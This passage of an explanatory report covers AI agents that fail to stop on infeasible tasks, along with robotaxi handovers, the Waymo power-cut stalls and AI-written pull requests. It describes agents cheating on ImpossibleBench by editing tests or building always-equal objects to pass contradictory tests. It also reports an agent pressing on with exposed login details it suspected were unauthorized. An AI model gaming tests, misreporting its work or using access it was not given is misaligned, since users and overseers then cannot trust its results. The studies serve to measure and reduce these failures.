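In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, by contrast, the model was least likely to stop correctly when the obstacle appeared late. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), at Salesforce, tested GPT-5.5 on command-line tasks and on customer service for a retailer. After they tuned the software around the model to reward both stopping and completing tasks, it stopped correctly on 44% of command-line tasks with a hidden obstacle, compared with 65% to 97% when the obstacle was visible earlier. In retail, it stopped correctly on 24% of tasks with a hidden obstacle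 and 67% to 68% of the others. Only nine of the command-line tasks had a hidden obstacle, and the two studies used different kinds of obstacle, so it is unclear how much the timing matters.

In both studies, agents often recognized an obstacle but still failed to handle it correctly. Before any tuning, GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 command-line tasks (84.4%) but handled only 26 of the 64 correctly (40.6%). One task asked it to recover eleven records when only five had ever existed. To pass, the agent had to avoid inventing a result, formally abort the task and give the right reason. Some failures may have been procedural, so the agent didn't necessarily ignore the obstacle in every task it failed. But Liu and colleagues similarly found that in 74% of the failures involving late obstacles, the agent had seen the evidence in a tool's output and gone ahead anyway.

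Chen and colleagues connect this gap to a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After investigating, OpenAI reported that one agent had acknowledged that using some exposed login details might be unauthorized, but the activity continued. OpenAI also listed persistence on apparently impossible tasks among the patterns that contributed to the incident.

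### Budgets that run out

An agent can also fail because it runs out of tokens, time or money. Ideally, it would warn someone while enough of the budget remained to try something else. Lin, Wang and colleagues tested whether agents can do this in *BAGEN*. They recorded an agent attempting a whole task with no budget constraint. Then they replayed the recording up to each step and asked the same model how much more it would need. It had to answer with a range or say that finishing within the budget was impossible.

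For example, an agent has 1,400 tokens to find out which college the author of *The Hobbit* attended. It uses 420 on its first search, 390 on the next and 180 on the answer, 990 in total. After the first search it still needs 570. If it estimates 450 to 700, the range contains the true figure, and its score depends on how narrow the range is:

score = 1 − (upper limit − lower limit) / tokens actually needed

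When the agent needs 570 more, an estimate with a range 250 wide scores 1 − 250/570 = 0.56. After the second search the agent needs only 180 more, and an estimate of 120 to 250 scores 1 − 130/180 = 0.28. The second range is narrower but scores lower because it is wider relative to what remains. A range that misses the true figure scores zero, as does declaring a task impossible when the agent would have completed it.

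Lin and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3 235B on box-pushing puzzles, questions that required searching, software repairs and managing a simulated warehouse. The models were usually too optimistic. In 17 of the 20 combinations of model and task type, they underestimated what they still needed more often than they overestimated it, at every stage of the work. Models that completed more tasks weren't much better at predicting whether they would succeed (correlation about 0.35).

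On runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Those predictions dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run. Some of them may have been reasonable, since a run that later failed could still have had a good chance of success at that point. Even so, such a late warning leaves the user little budget for redirecting the work.

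The researchers then calculated what would happen if the agent aborted the first time it answered "impossible".

| Model | Failed runs stopped early | Tokens saved on failed runs | Mistaken warnings per check on successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 58% | 64.1% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 55.7% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55% | 49.6% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 46% | 38.8% | 4.9% |
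| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37% | 28.2% | 2.2% |

The last column can mislead, because each run includes many checks and a single mistaken warning would end it. If the mistakes were independent, a run with nine checks and a 6.6% error rate per check would have a 46% chance of a false stop. But the mistakes must have been concentrated in a few runs, because the rule lowered overall success rates by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

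The savings don't account for the tokens the agent would use to make the estimates, which would matter more on short tasks. The rule saved almost nothing on the search questions because those runs usually ended before a warning could help.

Training can improve the warnings, though perhaps only for familiar work. Lin and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on the puzzles, and the accuracy of its predictions of success or failure rose from 25.5% to about 90%. The ranges it estimated still missed the true figure more than half the time. Trained models kept only 17% to 36% of their score when tested on a different kind of task.

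### Cheating instead of stopping

An agent can also appear to complete an infeasible task by breaking one of its constraints. In software, this often means getting a program to pass its tests without doing what the user asked. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took existing programming tasks and changed the tests to contradict the written specification. For instance, the specification might imply that a function should return 2 while the test requires 3. They told the agents to follow the specification, leave the tests alone and stop if a test was flawed, so any agent whose program passed must have cheated. The cheating rate underestimates false continuation because it leaves out agents that kept trying and failed.

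On realistic repair tasks in which one expected value was wrong, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time, compared with 70% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 54% for Claude Opus 4.1, 48% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 39% for OpenAI's o3. On short, self-contained problems, GPT-5 cheated only 2.9% of the time.

The agents cheated in several ways. In an example from the appendix of *ImpossibleBench*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 identified a faulty test, edited it against its instructions and reported the edit in its final summary. GPT-5 created an object that counted as equal to any piece of text, so that two incompatible tests could both pass. A reviewer who looked only at the test results would have approved both programs. The language models that the researchers used to detect cheating caught only 42% to 65% of it on the realistic tasks.

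Clearer instructions reduced cheating, but the size of the effect depended on the task. On short problems with contradictory tests, the strictest prompt reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%. On realistic tasks, a similar change reduced it only from 66% to 54%.

The original setup told agents to stop but gave them no proper way to do so. When their work failed the tests, the system sent it back with feedback and required them to continue for a fixed number of turns. Zhong and colleagues then let agents submit a phrase that flagged the problem for a person and ended the run immediately. On realistic tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. The change had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

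The option to stop and flag a task slightly reduced agents' success on ordinary tasks, probably in part because they sometimes stopped on tasks that could be completed. Each flag also takes up someone's time. But without a flag, the user may never learn that the test is wrong, and may use a program that does the wrong thing.

All of those models have newer successors, whose results vary widely. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave models 20 coding tasks made impossible by a contradictory test, under different conditions, for 120 runs per model. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in their combined 240 runs and reported the contradictory test in 238. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 103 of its 120 runs (86%), always by rewriting its solution to pass the bad test. It clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 19 of those 103.

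The same three models had also answered 200 written questions each about dilemmas of this kind, and none ever chose the shortcut. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers therefore didn't predict what it did when it had a program to finish. The results show that a recent model can still cheat on most impossible tasks, but they can't show exactly how much either company's models have changed, because the tasks differ from those in ImpossibleBench.

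### Balancing false continuations and false stops

Agents can reduce false continuations by stopping more often, without getting any better at telling which tasks are feasible. A statistic called Youden's J helps to distinguish better judgment from more frequent stopping. In this setting, it is the share of feasible tasks the agent does plus the share of infeasible tasks it declines, minus 1. An agent that decides at random scores about 0, however often it stops, and a perfect agent scores 1.

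In AgentAbstain, Gemini 3.1 Pro acted correctly on 90.5% of the tasks it should have done and declined 65.4% of the tasks it should have declined. The figures for Claude Opus 4.7 were 76.5% and 79.0%. Both models have a Youden's J (the sum of the two rates minus 1) of about 0.56, so they were about equally good at telling the two kinds of task apart, but Gemini was more inclined to go ahead.

The better choice between Gemini and Opus depends on how much time each type of mistake wastes and how many tasks are infeasible. In the hotel example, a false stop wastes 27 minutes and a false continuation wastes 23. If errors in AgentAbstain wasted the same amounts of time, Gemini would waste less time than Opus unless more than about 55% of tasks were infeasible. If the reviewer missed half of the failed bookings, a false continuation would waste 98 minutes on average, and Opus would be the better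 choice once about 22% of tasks were infeasible.

The agent should decline half of the tasks in AgentAbstain, probably a far higher share than in ordinary office work. If only 5 of every 100 tasks were infeasible, Opus, at its benchmark rates, would correctly decline about 4 of them but fail to do about 22 of the other 95. Some of those 22 would be failed attempts rather than refusals, but most of its refusals could still be mistaken. Users might then start to dismiss refusals, as clinicians do with alerts that are usually wrong.

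Chen and colleagues tested what happens when developers reward only correct stopping. They left GPT-5.5 unchanged and used an automated search to adjust its instructions and the software around it. On the command-line tasks used in the search, correct stops rose from 45.3% to 93.8%. But on new retail tasks, the version selected for stopping made 8 correct stops out of 32, no better than before. It also completed only 9 of 32 feasible tasks, down from 19.

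When the search also rewarded completing feasible tasks, the agent completed 19 of the 32 and made no false stops. It stopped correctly on 10 of the 32 infeasible tasks, but with one run per task, the difference between 8 and 10 could easily be chance.

On new command-line tasks, the version selected only for stopping completed 55.6% of feasible tasks, compared with 63.7% for the version rewarded for both stopping and completing tasks. Their false stop rates were 4.4% and 0.7%, so false stops explain less than half of the difference in completed tasks, and counting them alone would have understated the damage. Chen and colleagues ran the two searches separately, and chance may have contributed to the difference. Even so, developers should check how many feasible tasks an agent still completes after they tune it to stop.

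Some of the newest models show a similar trade-off when they review work. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), GPT-6 Astra accepted less wrong work than Claude Opus 5.5 (40.4% compared with 77.0%) but rejected far more correct work (58.4% compared with 7.8%). Astra's J, the share of wrong work it rejected minus the share of correct work it rejected, was 0.01, which is hardly better than guessing. Opus's was only 0.15.

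## Self-driving cars that reach their limits

When an AI agent aborts a hotel booking, the task stays unfinished until someone reads its report, but a car that can't continue its journey is still on the road, possibly with traffic behind it. The industry has two ways of dealing with this, which correspond to Levels 3 and 4 of J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International that grades how much of the driving a car does itself.

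A Level 3 car drives itself under certain conditions, such as on a highway in good weather, and the person in the driver's seat may look away from the road. When those conditions end, the car signals that person to take over. A Level 4 car can't rely on anyone inside to drive, so it has to bring itself to a minimal risk condition, usually by stopping at the side of the road.

### How a Level 3 car hands over

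UN Regulation 157 sets out how the handover to the driver must work in passenger cars that steer themselves along a highway lane. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* records that the original text, in force since January 2021, covered speeds up to 60 km/h. A major revision took effect in January 2023, according to the UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023). It raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and added provisions on changing lanes, stopping safely and responding to emergency vehicles.

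The handover starts with a transition demand, the regulation's term for a request to take over. If a limit is expected, such as the end of the highway, the car must issue the demand early enough that it could still stop in time if nobody responded. If the problem is unexpected, the car must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem. It must also shut off whatever the driver was watching on its built-in screens, as UNECE explains in the regulation's introduction. The car keeps driving during the demand and must make the warning more insistent within 4 seconds.

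The driver normally has at least 10 seconds to respond before the car begins a minimal risk maneuver. The car can start sooner only if it has a severe fault. During the maneuver, it switches on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill, normally braking no harder than 4 meters per second squared. In the original version, it did this in its own lane.

At 60 km/h, a car travels about 167 meters in 10 seconds and needs another 35 to stop when braking at that rate. At 130 km/h, it travels 361 meters and needs another 163 to stop, so it has to keep driving safely for over half a kilometer after a request for help.

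### How quickly people take over

In the largest review of the evidence, *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They defined takeover time as the time from the request, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver steers, brakes or presses a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, so ten seconds looks generous by comparison.

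Average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across test conditions, partly because drivers take longer when they are given more time. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown. In an earlier review, people with 3 seconds to respond took 1.14 seconds on average, and people with 7 seconds took 3.04. Drivers with time to spare may check their mirrors or adjust their seat before taking over, so a slow takeover isn't necessarily bad.

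The table shows how takeover times differed between conditions within the same studies.

| Difference in conditions | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 seconds |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 seconds |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 seconds |
| Hands-free visual task, such as watching a film | +0.29 seconds |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 second |
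| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 seconds |

The figures for closed eyes and signal type each come from five or fewer studies. The effect of a handheld device is also uncertain. It was only 0.56 seconds when Zhang, de Winter and colleagues adjusted for other differences between the studies. That was still larger than the effect of a hands-free visual task, probably because drivers need time to put the device down and move their hands to the wheel. The car can turn off films on its own screens, as Regulation 157 requires, but not a phone in the driver's hand.

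Average takeover times can't show whether 10 seconds is enough, because crashes depend on the slowest drivers. The averages also leave out people who never responded. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, so participants in the others knew that a late response couldn't hurt them.

### Why a quick response can mislead

Takeover time ends with the driver's first action. Several of the studies considered the takeover complete once the driver had turned the wheel by 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of the way. A driver can do either before noticing a motorcycle in the next lane. In some of the studies, drivers with little time or a heavy mental workload responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously. People in the UNRAVEL experiment could also resume the task quickly and still do the wrong step.

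*Simulating automated vehicle take-overs*, another review, looked separately at how quickly people take over and how well they then drive. Handheld tasks affected both. The review lists hands-free tasks, tiredness, alcohol and trust in the system only as factors that affected driving afterwards. A driver watching a film on a mounted screen might therefore take the wheel almost as fast as an attentive one but drive worse.

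The reviews even disagree about whether traffic slows takeovers. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues found that people took over more slowly when other vehicles were nearby, while *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, found faster takeovers in heavier traffic. Both could be true, since traffic gives a driver more to check and also more reason to hurry.

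Regulation 157 partly addresses this. If a driver only takes hold of the wheel, the car must also confirm that the driver is attentive, for example from where they are looking, before it hands over control. This is better than checking their hands alone, but someone can look at the road for a second or two without yet understanding what is happening on it.

### Asking someone outside the car

A Level 4 robotaxi has no backup driver, but it can still get help from a person. In remote assistance, staff at an operations center answer queries from the car, which still does the driving. Waymo, the leading robotaxi company in the United States, reports in *Advice, not control* (2026) that in February 2026 it had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or about one person for every 43 cars.

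In a February 2026 letter to Edward Markey, a US senator investigating the industry, Waymo explained how its staff advise its cars. When a situation is ambiguous, the car sends a request, and the software passes it to an available person with the right training, rather than to someone assigned to watch that car. That person might check whether someone has left the car or suggest a path around an obstacle, and is then free to take another request. The car can reject the advice, and it resolves the vast majority of requests itself before anyone answers. To decide how many staff it needs, Waymo uses records of past requests, broken down by city and time of day, and forecasts of how far its cars will drive.

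### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark at major intersections. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car sometimes also asks remote staff to confirm its decision. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller outages.

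This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 traffic lights that had lost power, but they also sent a sudden burst of requests to staff. The staff fell behind, and cars waited for answers on streets that were already congested. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

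*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), by the local public broadcaster KQED, reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis were stuck for two minutes or more. The Voice of San Francisco reports almost 1,600 stoppages. The figure seems more likely to be a count of stoppages than of cars, because one car can stall several times and 1,500 separate cars would be about half of Waymo's fleet, which is spread over six cities.

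Waymo eventually suspended the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. The company linked this decision to official advice to stay off the streets. According to the San Francisco Chronicle's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), the city's mayor, Daniel Lurie, said he had called the company and asked it to "get the cars off the road immediately". Waymo knew of 62 cars that its roadside crews or tow trucks had to retrieve.

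### How one cause can overwhelm the staff

Staffing based on past demand works well if cars run into trouble independently. As a hypothetical example, suppose 600 cars share 15 remote staff, and each request takes one minute to answer. On a normal day, each car asks about once every 100 minutes, which makes 6 requests a minute. If the requests are independent, more than 15 will arrive in about one minute out of 2,000, so the company might well conclude that it has too many staff.

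Then the power fails across the whole area, and each car needs help once every 20 minutes of driving. At first, 30 requests arrive per minute, twice as many as the staff can answer. Cars don't send new requests while they wait, so the queue eventually levels off, with half the cars standing still. The other 300 send 15 requests a minute, as many as the staff can answer. The cars need help only five times as often as usual, but the wait for an answer has grown from almost nothing to 20 minutes.

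The queue is like the one in Wang and colleagues' model of several agents sharing one person, except that here the cars all get stuck for the same reason. If the same staff serve other cities, a car there with a question unrelated to the power cut has to wait too.

A daily total would make the workload look manageable. If Waymo's 7,000 crossings had been spread evenly over ten hours and every one had needed a one-minute answer, 12 people could have kept up. Waymo hasn't said how many requests its cars sent or when, so outsiders can't tell how much of the backlog came from a sharp peak in requests and how much from questions that took unusually long to answer.

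In the invented example, the company could get rid of the queue by doubling its staff or halving the number of questions. Waymo says it has done some of both. It sent its cars a software update with information about regional power cuts, so that they cross dark intersections "more decisively". It also told the city that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, without giving numbers.

With fewer questions, cars also act without confirmation more often. During the power cut, police officers directed traffic by hand at some intersections, where a car could be wrong to treat the signal as a four-way stop. Waymo recalled its robotaxis in November 2026, partly because of how they handled manually controlled intersections, according to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. The recall doesn't show that the earlier update caused the problem, but mishandling such intersections is the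 kind of error to look for after reducing the number of checks.

### When a stopped car is in the way

The power cut also showed that a stopped car can be dangerous to people outside it. At least three Waymo vehicles directly held up emergency services, according to the county's transportation authority, SFCTA. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the outage.

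The stalled cars also took up the time of people who had never agreed to supervise them. The head of the city's emergency department says in KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* that emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders. One dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes. First responders had to move two of the cars themselves. A count of the requests that Waymo's staff answered would not include any of this time.

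*Driverless AV Safety and First Responders*, an August 2023 presentation by the City and County of San Francisco, shows that the fire department had already filed about 50 written reports of interference by driverless cars that year. Some cars had blocked the way to an emergency or the entrance to a fire station, and others had driven into an area where firefighters were working. The day before San Francisco's March 2026 hearing on the power cut, a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas.

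In its letter to Markey, Waymo says a car that loses contact with remote staff can keep driving to a suitable place to pull over. In the power cut, the cars apparently still had a connection but nobody was free to answer, and many waited where they were. A car that treated a long wait like a lost connection would at least try to get out of the way.

Flooding has led self-driving cars both to continue when they should have stopped and to stop where they blocked traffic. In May 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after one of them drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, a clear false continuation. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that in November, cars stopped at flooded streets in San Francisco and blocked intersections, and the company paused its service there again. In one case, a car stood in a flooded crosswalk while other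 drivers went around it. Heavy rain, like a power cut, affects many cars at once, so even if stopping is sensible for one car, it can close a street when several do it.

### What companies and regulators disclosed in 2026

At the March hearing, Waymo apologized and listed further changes, including more training for the people who answer its emergency hotline and a way to handle the most urgent problems first. Its representatives declined to say how long the cars had obstructed traffic or when the company would have more capacity. The fire and emergency departments wanted to send warnings about areas to avoid straight to Waymo's software, but the company wouldn't commit to that.

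From July 1, 2026, a California law requires self-driving car companies to run a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. Texas has introduced licensing and requires emergency response plans, after robotaxis blocked first responders there too, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). The California phone line helps firefighters with a car that is already in their way, but it doesn't ensure that someone answers the car's own request for help in time.

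All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to refused to reveal how often remote staff help their vehicles, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo argued that the raw number is a poor measure of how well its system drives, since the cars resolve most requests themselves. That may be true, but the number is essential for judging whether there are enough staff. If a request takes 30 seconds, 70 people can answer 140 requests a minute, enough for each of 3,000 cars to request help about once every 21 minutes. Nobody outside the company knows how close it comes to that limit on a normal evening.

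The Senate report focuses more on network delay, which averaged about 100 to 300 milliseconds at the companies that gave a figure. About half of Waymo's remote staff work in the Philippines, where the median delay is 250 milliseconds, compared with 150 for those in the United States. Markey's office considers this a safety risk, but a 100-millisecond difference can't explain why cars stood still for minutes. Markey had also asked how long, on average and at most, a car waits before a person starts to deal with its request. Less than two months after the power cut, Waymo replied that the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average and gave no maximum.

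Even a prompt answer from a remote worker can be wrong. Waymo's cars can reject bad advice, but the report cites a federal investigation that found one car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on a remote worker's incorrect information.

The companies also differ in how much they depend on an answer. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, said a truck must stay safe if nobody responds to its request, for instance by pulling off the freeway. Tesla lets its remote staff drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour. This could help clear a blocked lane, but it occupies one person per car for as long as it takes.

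Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, wants regulators to demand proof that robotaxis could cope with an earthquake, as Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports. An earthquake could knock out traffic lights and phone networks at the same time and block the places where cars normally pull over. Adding remote staff would help little if the cars couldn't reach them.

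## AI-written code and the people who review it

People who maintain open-source software, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to, have much the same problem with other people's AI agents as San Francisco's dispatchers had with Waymo's stalled cars. A proposed change, called a pull request, shows which lines the author wants to add or delete and explains why. A maintainer, who has authority over the project's code, decides whether to merge the change into the project or reject it, but the maintainer or another reviewer has to read it first.

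A programmer who approves an agent's commands usually wants the work done. With a pull request, the author and the reviewer are different people, and an agent saves only the author's time. Suppose a contributor thinks an accepted change is worth 60 minutes of their own time, and each review takes a maintainer 30 minutes. If the change takes 40 minutes to write, submitting it is worthwhile only if the chance of acceptance is above two in three. If an agent cuts the writing to 5 minutes, a chance above one in 12 is enough. If the acceptance rate falls from two in three to one in 12, the maintainer's review time for each accepted change rises from 45 minutes to six hours.

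### What agents send to open-source projects

Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, analyzed 33,707 pull requests that agents had submitted to 2,807 projects. The projects merged 28.3% of these pull requests within a minute, which is hardly enough time for a review. About 98% of these instant merges came from a single agent, OpenAI's Codex, and many were probably changes that the person running the agent accepted into their own project. Dao and colleagues, however, take the instant merges as a sign that agents do narrow tasks well. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found a similar lack of review in pull requests that people wrote with AI help, where 79% of those merged had no review or comment from anyone except the author.

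Projects accepted 68.7% of the pull requests that they didn't merge instantly. Some agents never responded to feedback, which Dao and colleagues call ghosting. They counted a pull request as ghosted if a person commented on it, no new code followed for more than 14 days and the project rejected it. The paper gives an overall ghosting rate of 3.8%, but it describes the denominator once as all 2,364 pull requests with human feedback and once as only the rejected ones. The definition leaves out open pull requests that nobody is working on.

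Abandoned work is only part of the burden, so the researchers also trained a model to predict which pull requests would take the most effort. It makes its prediction when a pull request is submitted, using features such as the number of lines changed, the types of file and whether the description includes a plan. A pull request counts as high-effort if its total of reviews and comments is in the top fifth. The 20% of pull requests that the model ranked most likely to be high-effort included 69% of those that were.

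Out of 1,000 pull requests, 200 of which take a lot of effort to review, the model would flag 138 of the high-effort ones and miss the other 62. It would also flag 62 that aren't high-effort. Picking 200 at random would catch about 40 high-effort ones. The model's AUC was 0.96 on later pull requests but 0.83 on projects it hadn't seen in training, so a project that adopts it without training it on its own data should expect worse results. A language model given only the descriptions had an AUC of 0.52, about the same as guessing.

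The model predicts only how much discussion a pull request will attract, so a "costly" one can be a large, valuable change as well as a hopeless one. Dao and colleagues suggest quickly rejecting complex pull requests that come without a plan, but a project that did this would also lose some changes it would have accepted after discussion.

The pull requests that maintainers complain about most may each take little time to handle. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests that maintainers had marked as slop, a common term for low-quality AI-generated content. They found 1,786. The median one changed 37 lines in two files and received one comment, and the median time to rejection was about six and a half hours. Dao's model mainly flags large changes, so it would miss most of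 these. The burden comes from their number, which rose from 62 in January 2026 to 335 in July.

Only 76 of the 10,000 projects had any, and two of them accounted for about 42% of the total. The total is a lower bound, because many maintainers reject such work without labeling it. The labels are also only the maintainers' opinions, and in 117 cases the only reason they gave was that the change looked AI-generated.

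In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 people in 31 countries who had experience reviewing code. These reviewers said they didn't reject pull requests simply because AI had written them. They wanted a limited change with a reason specific to the project, evidence of testing beyond the project's automatic checks, and an author who answers questions and takes responsibility for the code afterwards. The reviewer has to supply whatever is missing, and Rahman and colleagues call this missing work "reviewability debt". The survey relies on reviewers' own accounts, and they may be less patient in practice when they are tired and have many pull requests waiting.

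### Adding an AI reviewer

Projects can also use AI to review the code. In February 2025, GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code, introduced Copilot Reviewer, which comments on pull requests and leaves the final decision to a person. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) compared 689 maintainers who started using it with others who hadn't yet, across about 975,000 pull requests over two years.

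After adoption, maintainers had about 14% more review comments per pull request and reviewed 10% more pull requests. If both figures apply to the same typical maintainer, total comments rose by about a quarter. The maintainer's workload may not have risen by the same amount, because the study didn't measure hours and the count may include comments that Copilot wrote.

An assistant can increase the workload if it attracts more submissions. People sent many more pull requests in the first month, perhaps because they expected quick feedback, but the number later fell below that of the comparison group. Submissions from bots kept rising. Most of these bots followed fixed rules, for example to propose routine updates, and AI agents submitted only 1.7% of all pull requests. The study therefore can't show whether an AI reviewer attracts more agent-written code.

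One benefit was that people's pull requests got smaller. Those that Copilot reviewed were also merged at a rate about 4% higher than those it didn't review, but among bots' pull requests, the rate was about 21% lower for those it reviewed. Maintainers chose when to adopt the tool, and some may have done so because they expected a busy period, which would make its effect on workload look larger than it was.

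### A company that doubled its output

The best evidence that reviewers can absorb far more AI-written code comes from a mid-sized software company, whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI explains only part of this increase. In the study's preferred model, which removes the effects of company-wide changes, AI use raised output to about 1.46 times its earlier level.

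The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, fell slightly. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. But the company's total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its earlier level, so those rates imply about five times as many unmerged ones, and someone may have spent time on each.

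The number of people reviewing code grew only 1.5-fold, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. Automated reviewers took on much of the extra load. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. For every 1,000 pull requests the company had in early 2025, it had 3,100 in April 2026, and the table applies the study's percentages to those two numbers.

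| What people did | Early 2025 | April 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed it and wrote a comment | 390 | 650 | 1.7 times |
| Approved it without a comment | 500 | 1,460 | 2.9 times |
| Didn't review it | 110 | 990 | 9 times |

The typical reviewer still commented on only about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. As with permission prompts, an approval alone doesn't show whether anyone read carefully. Written comments are evidence of thought, but the number of reviews containing them barely kept pace with the number of reviewers.

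The revert rate could stay stable even if the missing reviews were needed, because developers revert a change only after somebody notices a fault and decides that undoing it is the best response. Suppose 2% of merged changes are faulty, and people notice and revert half of those. The revert rate is 1%, and another 1% of changes stay in the product with a fault. Now suppose 4% are faulty, but people notice and revert only a quarter of those because fewer of them read the code. The revert rate is still 1%, but the share of changes that stay in the product with a fault has tripled to 3%.

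Teams can also repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than the 1.8 times for all pull requests in the same analysis, but the analysis doesn't show whether these fixes repaired old faults or new ones. Developers were no more likely to follow their AI-written changes with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is mildly reassuring, but the check didn't count repairs by colleagues. Even if the share of changes needing repair stays the same, doubling the volume creates more work, and the number of reverts per developer rose 1.4 times.

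He and colleagues treat their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality and say they can't rule out slower damage. That seems right, since some faults appear only months later. The company was also an unusually favorable case, with no limit on AI spending and many new code repositories. In its older repositories, the gain in output was small and could have been due to chance.

Evidence is mixed on whether AI-written code slows individual reviews. At this company, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than others by the same author, after adjusting for size. In open-source projects, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests were merged faster on average than people's, though those from four of the five agents attracted more comments. Codex's instant merges may explain part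 of the difference.

A wider study, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), covers 224 organizations. It found that human comments per thousand lines of code fell for all pull requests, including those with no detectable AI involvement. Reviewers may be paying less attention, but they would also comment less if the code had improved.

### curl's bug bounty

Reports of security flaws create the same imbalance as pull requests, and maintainers can't dismiss them as quickly, because a report that looks foolish could describe a real danger. From 2019, the project behind curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data over the internet, paid people who found genuine security flaws. By July 2025, this bug bounty had uncovered 81 flaws and paid out more than $90,000.

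That month, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that the project was receiving about two reports a week. About 20% were obvious AI slop, and only about 5% had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. Each report occupied three or four members of the seven-person security team for half an hour to three hours each. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl.

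If each person spent an hour on each report, the team would spend 60 to 80 hours on reports for every real vulnerability. Obvious slop would take up only 12 to 16 of those hours. Most of the rest would go to invalid reports that Stenberg often suspected were AI-written but couldn't confidently identify as such. Even a perfect detector of AI text might have saved only a fifth of the time.

The project had already tried milder measures. In May 2025, Stenberg announced that people submitting reports would have to say whether they had used AI, and that he would immediately ban anyone who sent slop, as Willison recorded. Bans had little effect because people could open new accounts on HackerOne, the website that handled the reports. Stenberg also considered charging a refundable fee, but he thought it too hostile for an open project, and neither curl nor HackerOne had a way to collect it.

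AI was also finding real flaws by then. In one week of December 2025, the curl team received six reports, two of them clearly slop and one of them genuine. All three vulnerabilities then waiting for publication had been found with AI tools, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of December 13, 2025. The following month, the team received seven reports within 16 hours, and Stenberg decided to end the bug bounty payments to remove the incentive for bad submissions, according to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*.

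On February 1, 2026, curl ended its bounty and moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub. Fewer reports arrived at first, but Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of February 12, 2026 mentions slop in the new inbox too. The team soon decided the move was a mistake and returned to HackerOne on March 1, still without payments (Stenberg, 2026, *curl security moves again*).

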